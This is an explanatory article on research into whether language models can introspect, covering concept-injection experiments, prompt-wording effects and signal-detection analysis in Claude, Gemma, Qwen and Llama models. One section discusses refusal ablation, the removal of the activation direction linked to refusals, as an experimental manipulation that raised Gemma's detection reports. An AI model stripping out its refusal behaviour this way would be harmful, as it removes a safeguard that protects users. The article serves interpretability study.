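# Judging whether language models can introspect when standard tests underestimate them

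## What would it mean for a language model to be introspectively capable, and how is that tested?

In research on language models, introspection is a model's accurate report of its own internal states, caused by those states. Models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini readily describe what they were thinking, how they arrived at an answer, and whether anything seems odd, but most of these descriptions are weak evidence of introspection. The models learned to write from human text, including people's descriptions of their own minds, so a fluent description of an inner process may have nothing to do with any process inside the model. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 tries to avoid this problem by planting a known concept in the model's internal activity and asking whether the model notices anything.

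Mostly the models answer that they don't. But the answer depends on elicitation, which covers everything an experimenter does to get a model to show an ability: the prompt, the scoring rule, changes to the internal activity, extra training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of openly available models, reports that fairly small alterations to a model can raise its rate of correct detections several-fold. So a plain question put to an unaltered model may understate what the model can do, and it is not obvious how anyone would find out by how much. (All of this concerns a function, the ability to report on internal states. Whether a model has experiences is a separate question, which the experiments leave open.)

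### Inside the model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model used in several of the experiments. Each layer updates the list at every position by adding a result computed from that list and the lists at earlier positions. The running total is called the residual stream. The numbers computed while the model processes a text are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into output probabilities, one for each possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is.

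Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. The resulting base model continues documents and has no settled character. Supervised fine-tuning then uses example conversations to teach it to answer as an assistant. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked better than the other, and pushes the model towards the better one; direct preference optimization (DPO) is one method. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often follows. Everything after pre-training is called post-training. The assistant probably picks up most of its habits of speaking about itself during post-training, including, in many models, the habit of denying that it has thoughts or internal states.

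### What should count as introspection

The most permissive definition comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They apply this definition to two cases. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it wrote the poem. Its account included six stages of creative work, the last of which involved reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini cannot do this, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account imitates the way human writers talk. In the second case, a model estimates its own temperature setting. It has no direct access to the setting, but it can infer a low or high temperature from how tame or wild its recent text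 is. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the text and the text shaped the report. A test of introspection in this thin sense needs little more than a state the experimenter can vary and a report that varies correctly with it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a correct report with the right causal link to an internal state is not enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The sleeper can then report correctly, and for the right causal reason, whether they have a fever, but few people would call that introspection. The missing element is privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger: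 a person knows they are hungry without having to observe their own behaviour, and an onlooker has no such access. Song and colleagues define introspection as any process that informs a system about its internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge could manage with the same amount of computation or less.

This definition requires an outside observer in the experiment, usually a second model that sees the same prompt and output. Song and colleagues made this comparison for temperature with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, and found that models judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of the others. The models also nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. This is good evidence that they based their reports on how the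 text looked, but it seems weaker as evidence about privileged access in general. None of the judgements beat random guessing, so there was hardly any knowledge to which a model could have privileged access. Temperature also acts on the output probabilities after the layers have run, so it affects the activations only through the words already chosen.

A fairer target would be a state that does sit in the activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, worked with states of this kind in Claude, the family of models made by his employer Anthropic, and he set four criteria for a report on them:

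- *Accuracy*: the description of the state is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it the phrase is accurate and ungrounded.
- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the model, without a detour through text the model has already written.
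- *Metacognitive representation*: the model has internally registered the fact that it is in this state, before or while the words come out.

In 2024 Anthropic amplified the representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then talked about the bridge incessantly. *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) reports that the model showed no sign of recognising its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly. Internality excludes this kind of recognition, because any reader of the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

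The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is hard to test. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who pushes a model's activations towards the word "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the push makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model may not have recognised anything before it finished the sentence. Lindsey does not claim to show metacognitive representation directly. Instead, he asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A push towards "love" makes the word "love" more likely, but there is no obvious reason why it should make "yes" more likely, so a correct "yes" suggests a further step between the state and the answer.

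Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that no such question can be enough. They define privileged access in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If t is the input, h(t) the activations it produces and y(t) the correct answer, then I(t; y(t)) should be low and I(h(t); y(t)) high, meaning that the activations reveal much more about the correct answer than the input does. They grant that the basic planted-concept test meets this condition by construction, since the prompt is the same whether or not the experimenter has planted a concept. But a language model does everything by computing on activations. A model that labels a film review as positive also reads that label off its activations, and nobody credits it with introspecting on its sentiment. Introspection in their strong sense is a second-order process, a computation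 that takes another of the system's own computations as its object. They think that establishing such a process requires evidence about the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

All these definitions require an accurate report of one's own internal states that is caused by those states, which is the plain meaning of introspection. The stricter definitions add conditions. The differences matter because the same experimental result can satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition easily, Song and colleagues' with some care, and Singh and colleagues' not at all.

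### One trial, step by step

Lindsey's method is called concept injection. To get a vector for the concept of bread, for example, the experimenter gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations in one layer at the last token before the answer begins. The model is about to talk about bread at that point, but the activations also contain other information, such as that this is a request and that an answer should follow. To remove that information, the experimenter makes the same recording for 100 other words, from "desks" to "enigmas", and subtracts their average from the recording for bread. The result is a steering vector, a direction that represents the concept and can be added to the model's activations. Lindsey made 50 such vectors for his main experiment.

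There are other ways to make a concept vector. For his best-known example, Lindsey made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses many pairs of prompts, each with one request to talk about the concept and one to talk about anything, and extracts the main direction in which the two differ. It also checks its vectors before using them. With the "cat" vector switched on, the model spontaneously talks about cats. This check matters because a model can hardly report a concept that the vector failed to carry.

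In the notation of *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the experimenter then injects the steering vector v by replacing the activations H at the chosen layer with H + α·v, where α is the injection strength. The remaining layers process the altered activations as usual. Strengths are hard to compare across studies because vectors may be scaled differently. *Detecting the Disturbance* rescales every vector to length one, so α is the length of the added vector, whereas for a vector at its natural length, a strength of 2 means twice that length.

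In the prompt, the user introduces himself as a researcher who can see the model's internals and can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind. He says he will do this on half of the trials and use the other half as controls. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, he announces trial 1 and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts at the line break just before the words "Trial 1" and continues through the model's whole answer. A control trial uses the same text with no injection, so until the model starts to write, it can distinguish the two kinds of trial only by its activations. After that, the injected concept may appear in the answer, and the model could detect it by reading what it has written.

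This is why word order matters in the scoring. Lindsey had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge every answer. A trial counts as a success if the answer is coherent, affirms that the model noticed something, and names the right concept, but the affirmation must come before the concept word or together with it. An answer that opens with "bread" fails, even if it goes on to discuss injected thoughts at length. The judge's instructions are otherwise lenient. For example, an answer passes if the model says it finds itself drawn to the idea of bread.

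The *detection rate* is the share of injection trials in which the model reports noticing something, or P(detect | injection). The *false-positive rate* is the share of control trials in which it does so, or P(detect | no injection). Neither rate means much alone. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported noticing something in about 40% of injection trials at low and moderate strengths, but also in 42.3% of control trials. *Identification* is naming the injected concept correctly. Researchers can count it together with detection, or they can force it by writing the start of the model's answer ("Yes, I detect an injected thought") and letting the model complete the sentence. The second method separates the ability to name the concept from the willingness to report one.

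Detecting an injected concept is more interesting than naming it, because to say correctly whether a concept was injected, the model must in some way register that its activations do not fit the rest of the conversation. Naming is less surprising, since adding a "bread" direction to a late layer could easily lead the model to produce the word "bread". Models can also detect a concept without naming it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applies the test to models that take images as well as text. One model detected 44.7% of 150 injected concepts and both detected and named 34.7%, with false alarms in 0.3% of 972 trials without an injection.

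### What Lindsey found

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and most other Claude models scored lower. Versions with different post-training gave noticeably different results. Across 100 control trials, Lindsey saw no false positives in any of the released, fully trained models. A trial counted as a success only if the model detected the injection and correctly named the injected concept, so the 20% is not comparable with rates in other papers that count detection alone.

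Lindsey ran only 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so a 20% success rate means ten successes, with a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. He also searched over layers and four strengths and reported the best setting, which tends to inflate the measured success rate. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, the success rate was 38.0% on the 50 concepts used to choose the setting and 33.0% on 100 new ones, though part of that gap may be chance. The basic finding still stands, because ten detections that also name the right concept, with no false alarms, are very hard to explain by chance.

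Lindsey checked whether the injections simply made the model more inclined to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Yes answers did not become more common, which rules out a crude bias towards yes. The result may not rule out a subtler bias, because the model has learned firm answers to questions like these but probably not to the question of whether someone has tampered with its activations.

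At low injection strengths, the model most often failed by reporting that it detected nothing. Some of these injections may have been too weak, but the model missed certain concepts even at strengths that were enough for others. Very strong injections caused what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the concept takes over the answer. For example, a model with "vegetables" injected wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled. Anthropic describes a "sweet spot" between too weak and too strong. With injections into later layers, the model sometimes noticed the concept partway through its answer. In one case it denied any injected thought, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", stopped to call that odd, and then correctly reported amphitheaters. This counts as a failure, which fits the internality criterion because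 the model may have noticed the concept by reading its own sentence. A few models with altered post-training also claimed to detect injections on control trials.

In the most puzzling failures, the model denies detecting an injected thought while mentioning the injected concept. With "ocean" injected, one answer read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Nothing else in the conversation concerned the sea, so the vector clearly influenced the output. Lindsey counts the trial as a failure but allows that some introspective process may have occurred and been masked by something like an impulse to refuse. Alternatively, the vector may have raised the probability of sea-related words, as steering vectors do, without any part of the network registering that something was unusual. The transcript fits both explanations equally well, because the vector's influence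 on the text shows that the concept was present in the model but not whether the model detected it.

### What a "no" leaves open

Ordinary denials, which don't include even a stray mention of the ocean, are also hard to interpret. When a model writes that it detects nothing, nothing in the network may distinguish the trial from a control trial. In that case the ability is absent, at least for this concept at this strength, and no change of method will reveal it. But the network might also carry a difference that falls below the model's threshold for saying yes, which psychologists call the criterion. A model with hardly any false positives could well have a high criterion. Or post-training may have taught the model to give a stock denial whenever someone asks about its thoughts, regardless of what its activations contain. The wording of the question may also be at fault, because it refers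 to "thoughts" in a "mind", and a model could hold the relevant information without connecting it to those words.

Lindsey's scoring treats all of these the same way. In one of his sample answers, a model says that it has no thoughts or mental states and so cannot detect injected ones. The judge must mark this as a failure, just as it would a simple report of having found nothing. Opus 4.1 failed on about four in five injection trials. Some of those answers were garbled or came too late, but the success rate doesn't show how many of the other failures came from a lack of ability and how many from a failure to report.

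## How much does the wording of the question change the measured rate?

The simplest way to test whether the question's wording affects the measured rate is to reword it and change nothing else. One such change made little difference in Claude Opus 4.1. A model might claim a detection only because the claim gives it an opening to talk about the injected concept, so Lindsey tried a prompt that let it bring up a concept whether or not it claimed to have noticed anything. The detection rate was 18% (9 of 50 trials), compared with about 20% with the original wording.

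Prompt wording can greatly change how Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alibaba's openly available programming model, responds to injected concepts. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, reported that better prompting improves the model's detection of these concepts, and *Latent Introspection* followed up by testing a grid of 24 prompts. The same kind of injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% with one prompt and from 0.8% to 39.9% with another.

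### Injecting a concept into the conversation's past

Lindsey's injections stay on while the model writes its answer, so the vector also acts on the words of the answer. *Latent Introspection* avoids this by using the model's key-value (KV) cache. As a transformer processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later positions draw on that token, and the value is what they receive from it. Neither changes afterwards, so the software stores both in the cache and reuses them for every later token. An experimenter can therefore steer the model while it processes the opening of a conversation, switch the steering off, and continue from a cache that still holds the altered keys and values.

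The conversation opens with a message from the researcher and a fixed reply. While the model processes this first turn, the researchers apply the steering vector for one concept in layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then remove the vector and add a second message that asks the question and tells the model to begin with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no". They start the model's reply with "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next token is "yes".

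As in Lindsey's test, injection and control trials use the same text, but here the model wrote none of it, and the vector is removed before the model reaches the question. If the probability of "yes" differs between the two kinds of trial, the difference must have come through the cache.

The study measured the probability that the model's answer would begin with "yes", rather than sampling answers. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, who ran the study, explain in a separate write-up that it would take thousands of sampled answers per prompt to see a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point. Because the probabilities cover only one word, 39.9% means that about two in five answers would begin with "yes" at a temperature of 1, not that two in five would go on to describe the right concept. The researchers could not get this model to name injected concepts freely. The figures are also averages over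 nine concepts, including cats, death and programming, which the researchers picked partly because the model detected them well. An arbitrary set of concepts would probably give lower rates, although this matters less when comparing prompts.

### Four framings and six backgrounds

Each prompt contains a framing, which describes the experiment, and sometimes background text. The accurate framing follows Lindsey's wording and includes the question "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" In an inaccurate framing, the model is falsely told that the researcher has finetuned its weights towards a concept. In a vague one, it is told only that the researcher can make a concept more salient, not how, and is asked whether some concept seems particularly salient right now. In the poetic framing, it reads about concepts that echo and reverberate, and is asked whether anything lingers.

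The background is either empty or one of five documents of similar length. The explanatory document first tells the model that it may have heard, incorrectly, that it cannot introspect. It then describes how information about earlier states can travel through the cache, and ends with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The other four documents are meaningless filler ("Lorem ipsum"), a poetic text about salience, a cheerful text about growing vegetables on a balcony, and a short history of introspection in human psychology.

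With the accurate framing and no document, the injection has almost no effect on the answer. The model is told on every trial, including controls, that an injection has taken place. It still assigns less than 1% probability to "yes", so "no" is evidently a strong default.

With the explanatory document, the probability of "yes" rises to 39.9% on injection trials and to 0.8% on control trials. The document may have made the model more likely to say yes in general, since it multiplied the odds of a "yes" on control trials by about four. The same increase on injection trials would have raised the probability from 0.3% to only about 1.2%. The measured 39.9% is more than thirty times as high, so nearly all of the rise on injection trials depends on the injection.

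The gardening text tests whether an encouraging, contradicting tone is enough to produce the effect. Like the explanatory document, it opens by correcting something the model may have heard, in this case that it cannot grow vegetables on a small balcony. The history of human introspection tests whether the topic is enough. The researchers compare prompts by balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" on injection trials and the probability of "no" on control trials, so chance is 50%. Under the accurate framing, the explanatory document reaches 70% and no other document exceeds 57%. In this model, neither tone nor topic explains the effect.

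In *Latent Introspection*, the document about AI introspection works even better under the framing that misdescribes the experiment, where balanced accuracy reaches 84%. Its effect therefore doesn't depend on a correct account of what the researcher has done, and the improvement may not show that the model understood the explanation and used it. An earlier abstract credited the improvement to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". The current abstract more cautiously describes the document as "arguing that AI introspection is possible".

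### Why would a vaguer question do better?

With the vague framing, the measured rate is 68% without any document and between 72% and 84% with one. It is highest with the filler text, which is meaningless Latin and adds little under the accurate framing. So for this model, the rate is higher when the question withholds the mechanism and comes with filler than when it describes the experiment accurately and comes with a relevant explanation.

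*Latent Introspection* offers two hypotheses. The first is that post-training has taught the model to deny having internal states, and that any mention of its internals triggers the denial. On this account, the accurate framing triggers the denial, and only a sufficiently convincing document can overcome it. The vague and poetic framings don't trigger it, so a document about model internals has nothing to overcome and may even make the results worse. One result fits this hypothesis rather well. In a separate test of whether the model could identify the injected concept, the explanatory document gave the worst results of all the backgrounds under the poetic framing, while the history of human introspection, which covers the same topic without mentioning AI, gave the best.

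The second hypothesis is that a model represents "what seems prominent right now" more naturally than "what someone did to my activations". Its training text contains many descriptions of what people have on their minds, but very little about language models noticing tampering.

The researchers tested neither hypothesis and say their evidence cannot separate the two. If the first is right, the vague question measures the same ability with less interference, and the accurate question underestimates it. If the second is right, the vague question may be measuring something easier. An injected concept is presumably salient to the model in some sense, so the model could answer "yes" because the concept is present, without recognizing that anything is out of place. The researchers accept this as a limit of their results.

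Neither hypothesis explains the success of the filler. The document sits inside the first message, which the model processes while the steering vector is on, so any document, even a useless one, adds hundreds of tokens whose keys and values carry the injected concept. This may partly explain why every document improves results with the vague framing, but not why filler does best. Perhaps a text about tomatoes or the nature of attention introduces salient concepts of its own, which make "yes" a reasonable answer on control trials as well, while Lorem ipsum introduces none. Both explanations are guesses, but putting the document in a part of the conversation that the steering does not affect would be an easy way to test them.

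### The same grid in two larger models

The researchers repeated the grid with three sets of steering vectors in Qwen2.5-72B and in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. No single prompt worked best for every model, so the results don't provide a standard question to ask.

| Accurate framing, balanced accuracy | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
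| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In Qwen2.5-72B, every document helps a great deal, including the explanatory one, with accuracy between 79% and 94% whatever the text is about. The controls that ruled out length, tone and topic in the smaller model therefore don't rule them out here, and the larger number of steered tokens looks like a serious possible explanation. This model's highest accuracy, 96.6%, came from combining the false story about finetuned weights with the poetic text about salience.

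Adding a paragraph of context can change the conclusion about Qwen2.5-72B. Singh and colleagues reported that the model did not reproduce the detection effect in their setup. *Latent Introspection* also found only weak detection, at 55%, without a document, but found strong detection when it added one. The setups differ in other ways, so the missing document may not be the whole explanation, but a researcher who had tried only the bare question would have had little reason to suspect that stronger detection was possible.

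Without the explanatory document, an injection raises Llama-3.3-70B's probability of answering "yes" by 50.5 percentage points, a larger effect than the document produces in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. With the document, Llama's probability of "yes" on control trials rises to 97%, and its accuracy of 37.9% implies a probability of about 73% on injection trials. The injection therefore still affects the answer, but it now lowers the probability of "yes" by about 24 points. A model with no information about the injection would be expected to score at chance, not below it. Llama seems instead to be answering "yes" almost automatically, regardless of the question, with the injection interfering with that response.

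### Seven prompts and six dialogue formats

The measured rate varied less in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which changed the wording of the prompt in seven ways while keeping the injection the same. It tested Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from Alibaba. These experiments use Lindsey's procedure, with the injection on throughout and a judge model scoring written answers.

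| Prompt | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Lindsey's wording | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Adds "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice" | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Skeptical | Claims that only 20% of trials have an injection and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
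| Structured | Demands the format "Detection: Yes/No" | Detection suppressed in Gemma only |
| Hints | Describes injections as "strong associations" or something "on the tip of your tongue" | Less detection, more false positives |
| Unprompted | Says nothing about injections and asks "Notice anything unusual?" | Less detection, more false positives |

The alternative and anti-reward prompts both test whether the model says "yes" as a pretext for talking about the injected concept. The alternative prompt lets the model talk about the concept without claiming a detection, and the anti-reward prompt penalizes talking about it. The model still detected injections under both prompts, so a tendency to bring up the concept is a poor explanation of the "yes" answers. The skeptical prompt understates the true share of injections, which was half, and tells the model to be conservative, but detection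 did not fall to zero.

The two prompts that failed need not contradict the success of the vague framing in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because the models, procedures and prompts all differ. The vague framing is vague only about the mechanism. It still tells the model that a researcher makes one concept more salient on half of the trials and leaves the other half as controls. According to a summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the hints and unprompted versions give less context about the injection setup. Without that context, a model has little basis for deciding what counts as unusual, and almost any conversation contains something that would qualify.

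The effect of the structured prompt is harder to explain. Detection survives it in Qwen3-235B, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* considers consistent with introspection being more robust in larger models. But Qwen and Gemma come from different companies and were trained on different data, so size is only one of many differences between them. Gemma's phrasing suggests another possible explanation. When "chocolate" was injected, one of its successful answers began, "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes. I detect something." A format that requires the verdict immediately would remove the words before "Yes", and this would hurt a model more if it needs a few tokens before it can reach that answer. No experiment has tested this, but if it is right, an answer format that evaluators like because it is easy to score can hide an ability.

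In the same study, the researchers also varied the format of the dialogue, but only for Gemma. The default is the chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Gemma still detected injections, less often but with no false positives, when the researchers wrote the dialogue as plain text, removed the speaker roles, or asked the "user" to do the detecting. Gemma confabulated, reporting injected thoughts on trials without an injection, in two other formats. In one, a researcher called Alice questions an AI called Bob, and in the other, the model writes a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. This is unsurprising, since a story about an AI asked to examine itself is more interesting if the AI finds something. The training that keeps Gemma from reporting false positives seems to apply mostly to the assistant character and does not reliably carry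 over to characters Gemma writes about.

Even changing the trial number in the prompt can also produce false positives. The researchers varied this number from 1 to 10 to create ten variants of the same trial, and Gemma's false-positive rate was zero within that range. But some numbers outside it produce systematic confabulation. With "Trial 30", the model reliably reports a thought about apples when nobody has injected anything, and it is unknown why. Detection rates also rise gradually with the trial number, although the ranking of concepts from easy to hard stays much the same.

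The apples may be easier to explain than the effect of the number. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) examines trials in which a model correctly claimed to detect a concept but named the wrong one. "Apple" made up 74.8% of these wrong guesses in Qwen3-235B. It was also the most common wrong guess in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. Such models seem to default to "apple" when they have answered "yes" but have no concept to name. If Gemma is similar, "Trial 30" only leads it to answer "yes", and "apple" is the default guess that follows.

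Lederman and Mahowald also changed one word of the scripted opening, replacing the model's "Ok" with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread". False positives stayed at zero. In Qwen3-235B, the detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points (from 22.7% to 34.1%, at one injection layer), while correct identification rose by up to 17.7 points (from 6.1% to 23.8%, at another). A prompt can therefore help a model name an injected concept more than it helps the model detect one, and a success rate that requires both would hide this difference.

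Lederman and Mahowald call the method "highly prompt-sensitive", while *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls detection somewhat robust, and both studied Qwen3-235B. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the seven prompts above mostly reword one question, whereas Lederman and Mahowald also used similar prompts to ask different questions. They found that an injection can make the model answer "yes" to some of those as well.

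### Coaching a model to say yes

Wording alone can't make a model's answers differ between injection and control trials. If they do differ, the injection influenced them, whether the prompt is silly or sensible. Finding no difference under one prompt is much weaker evidence about the model's ability, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B looks incapable or fairly capable depending on one page of text.

Each new prompt also needs its own control trials. Someone who gave Llama-3.3-70B the explanatory document and tested it only with injections would see it answer "yes" about 73% of the time and might conclude that the model can introspect. But the document coaches this model by stating that it can introspect and including an abstract in which other models succeed, and the model then answers "yes" whether or not anything was injected.

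Coaching can also do harm by bringing a model close to indecision, where a disturbance of any kind may tip the answer. With the accurate framing and the poetic document, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gives "yes" a probability of 47% on control trials, and an injection lowers it. A shift from a starting point like that is weak evidence of detection even when it goes the right way. The explanatory document leaves the same model at 0.8% on control trials, nowhere near indecision, which makes its effect much harder to dismiss. (The study's control questions, on matters other than introspection, address the same worry from another side.)

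*Latent Introspection* gives further evidence against mere coaching, from a test where encouragement to say yes would not help the model answer correctly. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They then measured how much the answers, read from one of the last layers, revealed about the true concept. With nine equally likely concepts, a perfect score is 3.17 bits. Under the accurate framing, the score was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document.

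These scores reflect uneven performance across concepts. In the 1.05-bit condition, the model picked "programming" almost every time that was the correct answer, but it also picked it on 43% of trials overall, and it practically never recognised cats or bread. Choosing correctly from the list also shows only that the concept persists in the model and can guide a choice. Lederman and Mahowald object that this falls short of recognising the concept as an injection, and the researchers accept the point. Detection and identification were also not consistently related across the 24 prompts. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that produced a larger rise in "yes" answers on injection trials also tended to give better identification (a correlation of 0.68), but the best identification came from a prompt under which detection was at chance. The larger models showed no significant relation.

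The explanatory document may still have taught Qwen2.5-Coder-32B something about how to answer. For example, its account of the cache may have shown the model that a trace of an earlier disturbance counts as an "injected thought", or its assurance that models can introspect may have suggested that an AI model is allowed to report one. No prompt in the grid contains the account or the assurance without the other.

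## How can unwillingness to report be told apart from inability to detect?

A model's "no" on an injection trial can come from a lack of information, a high threshold for saying "yes" or a stock denial, and the detection rate can be the same in all three cases. Psychologists face the same problem in hearing tests, where a cautious listener and a partly deaf one can miss the same number of faint tones. They tell the two apart with signal detection theory, which compares how often a listener reports a tone when there is one and when there is none.

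### Evidence and the threshold for "yes"

Signal detection theory treats the evidence on each trial as a single number. This number varies from trial to trial, following one bell curve when there is no signal and another, with a higher average, when there is. The curves usually overlap, so a control trial can produce more evidence than an injection trial. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both correct detections and false alarms, but does not change the curves.

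*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models act, gives the standard formulas. H is the hit rate, which is the detection rate in an injection experiment, and FA is the false-alarm rate, which is the false-positive rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the two curves' averages, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the observer can only guess. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

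An observer with a sensitivity of exactly 1 can have very different hit rates, depending on the criterion. (This table and all later values of d′ and c for injection experiments are the author's arithmetic.)

| Criterion c | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 1 |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 1 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.6% | 1 |

An experimenter who looked only at the hits would think the observer could detect the signal fairly well when the criterion was 0 but could barely detect it when the criterion was 2.

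Hit rates can also rank models in the wrong order. At an injection strength of 2, the post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B claimed a detection on only 10.8% of injection trials, but with no recorded false alarms. The base version says "yes" about four times as often, but at about the same rate with or without an injection, so it can't tell the two kinds of trial apart (its d′ is about zero).

A question that gets fewer "yes" answers can be better at separating trials with an injection from trials without one. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, affirmative answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, a d′ of 0.64. His standard question succeeded on only about 20% of injection trials but produced no false alarms in 100 control trials. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 3%, its d′ would be about 1.0.

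### Did refusal ablation make Gemma more sensitive?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a large effect from refusal ablation, which removes the component of the activations linked to refusing requests. In Gemma 3 27B at strength 2, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0.0% to 7.3%. The paper concludes that refusal mechanisms inhibit true detection and reduce false positives. A high criterion for reporting would have both effects too, so it is worth checking whether sensitivity changed at all.

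After ablation, z(63.8%) is 0.35 and z(7.3%) is −1.45, so d′ is 1.81 and c is 0.55. Before ablation, z(10.8%) is −1.24, but z(0%) is minus infinity, which would make the sensitivity infinite. That is clearly wrong. No false alarms in a limited number of trials does not mean that false alarms never happen. A common fix is to pretend that half a false alarm occurred, which means a rate of 0.5% with 100 control trials and 0.05% with 1,000. The answer then depends on how many control trials the experimenter happened to run:

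| Gemma 3 27B | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5% (assumed) | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Default | 0.12% (assumed) | about 1.8 | 2.14 |
| Default | 0.05% (assumed) | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| After refusal ablation | 7.3% (measured) | 1.81 | 0.55 |

Ablation made the answers more sensitive if the default model's true false-alarm rate is above about 0.12%, and less sensitive if it is below that. The criterion fell by more than one standard deviation under every assumption in the table, so the model became more ready to say "yes". But the published rates don't establish whether sensitivity also rose.

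*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate in many of its comparisons, but this doesn't separate unwillingness to report from inability to detect. In this case the difference grows from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points. An observer with a constant sensitivity (d′) of 1.81 would show nearly the same growth just by lowering its criterion for reporting from 2.14 to 0.55. Balanced accuracy, the measure in *Latent Introspection*, has the same weakness because it equals 50% plus half of that difference.

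All of this assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is doubtful for injection experiments. Control trials share almost the same text, whereas injection trials also differ in the injected concept, and some concepts are much easier to detect than others. At strength 4, Gemma detected 55 of 500 concepts on at least 90% of trials and never detected 63 of them. The curve for injection trials is therefore probably wider. If it were 1.5 times as wide, the break-even false-alarm rate would fall from 0.12% to about 0.006%, or one in 16,000 control trials. That would make a real gain in sensitivity more likely, but 1.5 is only a guess.

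Researchers could measure the width from hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, which they could get, for example, by asking for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used such ratings in a pilot study on a different task, in which four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a human or an AI. With every prompt tried, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message as more AI-like than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. The labels alone would have suggested that Opus could hardly recognise AI text.

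For the smallest model in the pilot, GPT-5.4-mini, the same figure was between 20% and 34%, which is worse than guessing. Laubrock points out that a bias can't cause this, because it shifts the threshold for all texts alike. The model's evidence must therefore rank the texts in the wrong order. Llama-3.3-70B seems to be a similar case, because with the explanatory document, an injection made it less likely to say "yes" (d′ of about −1.3).

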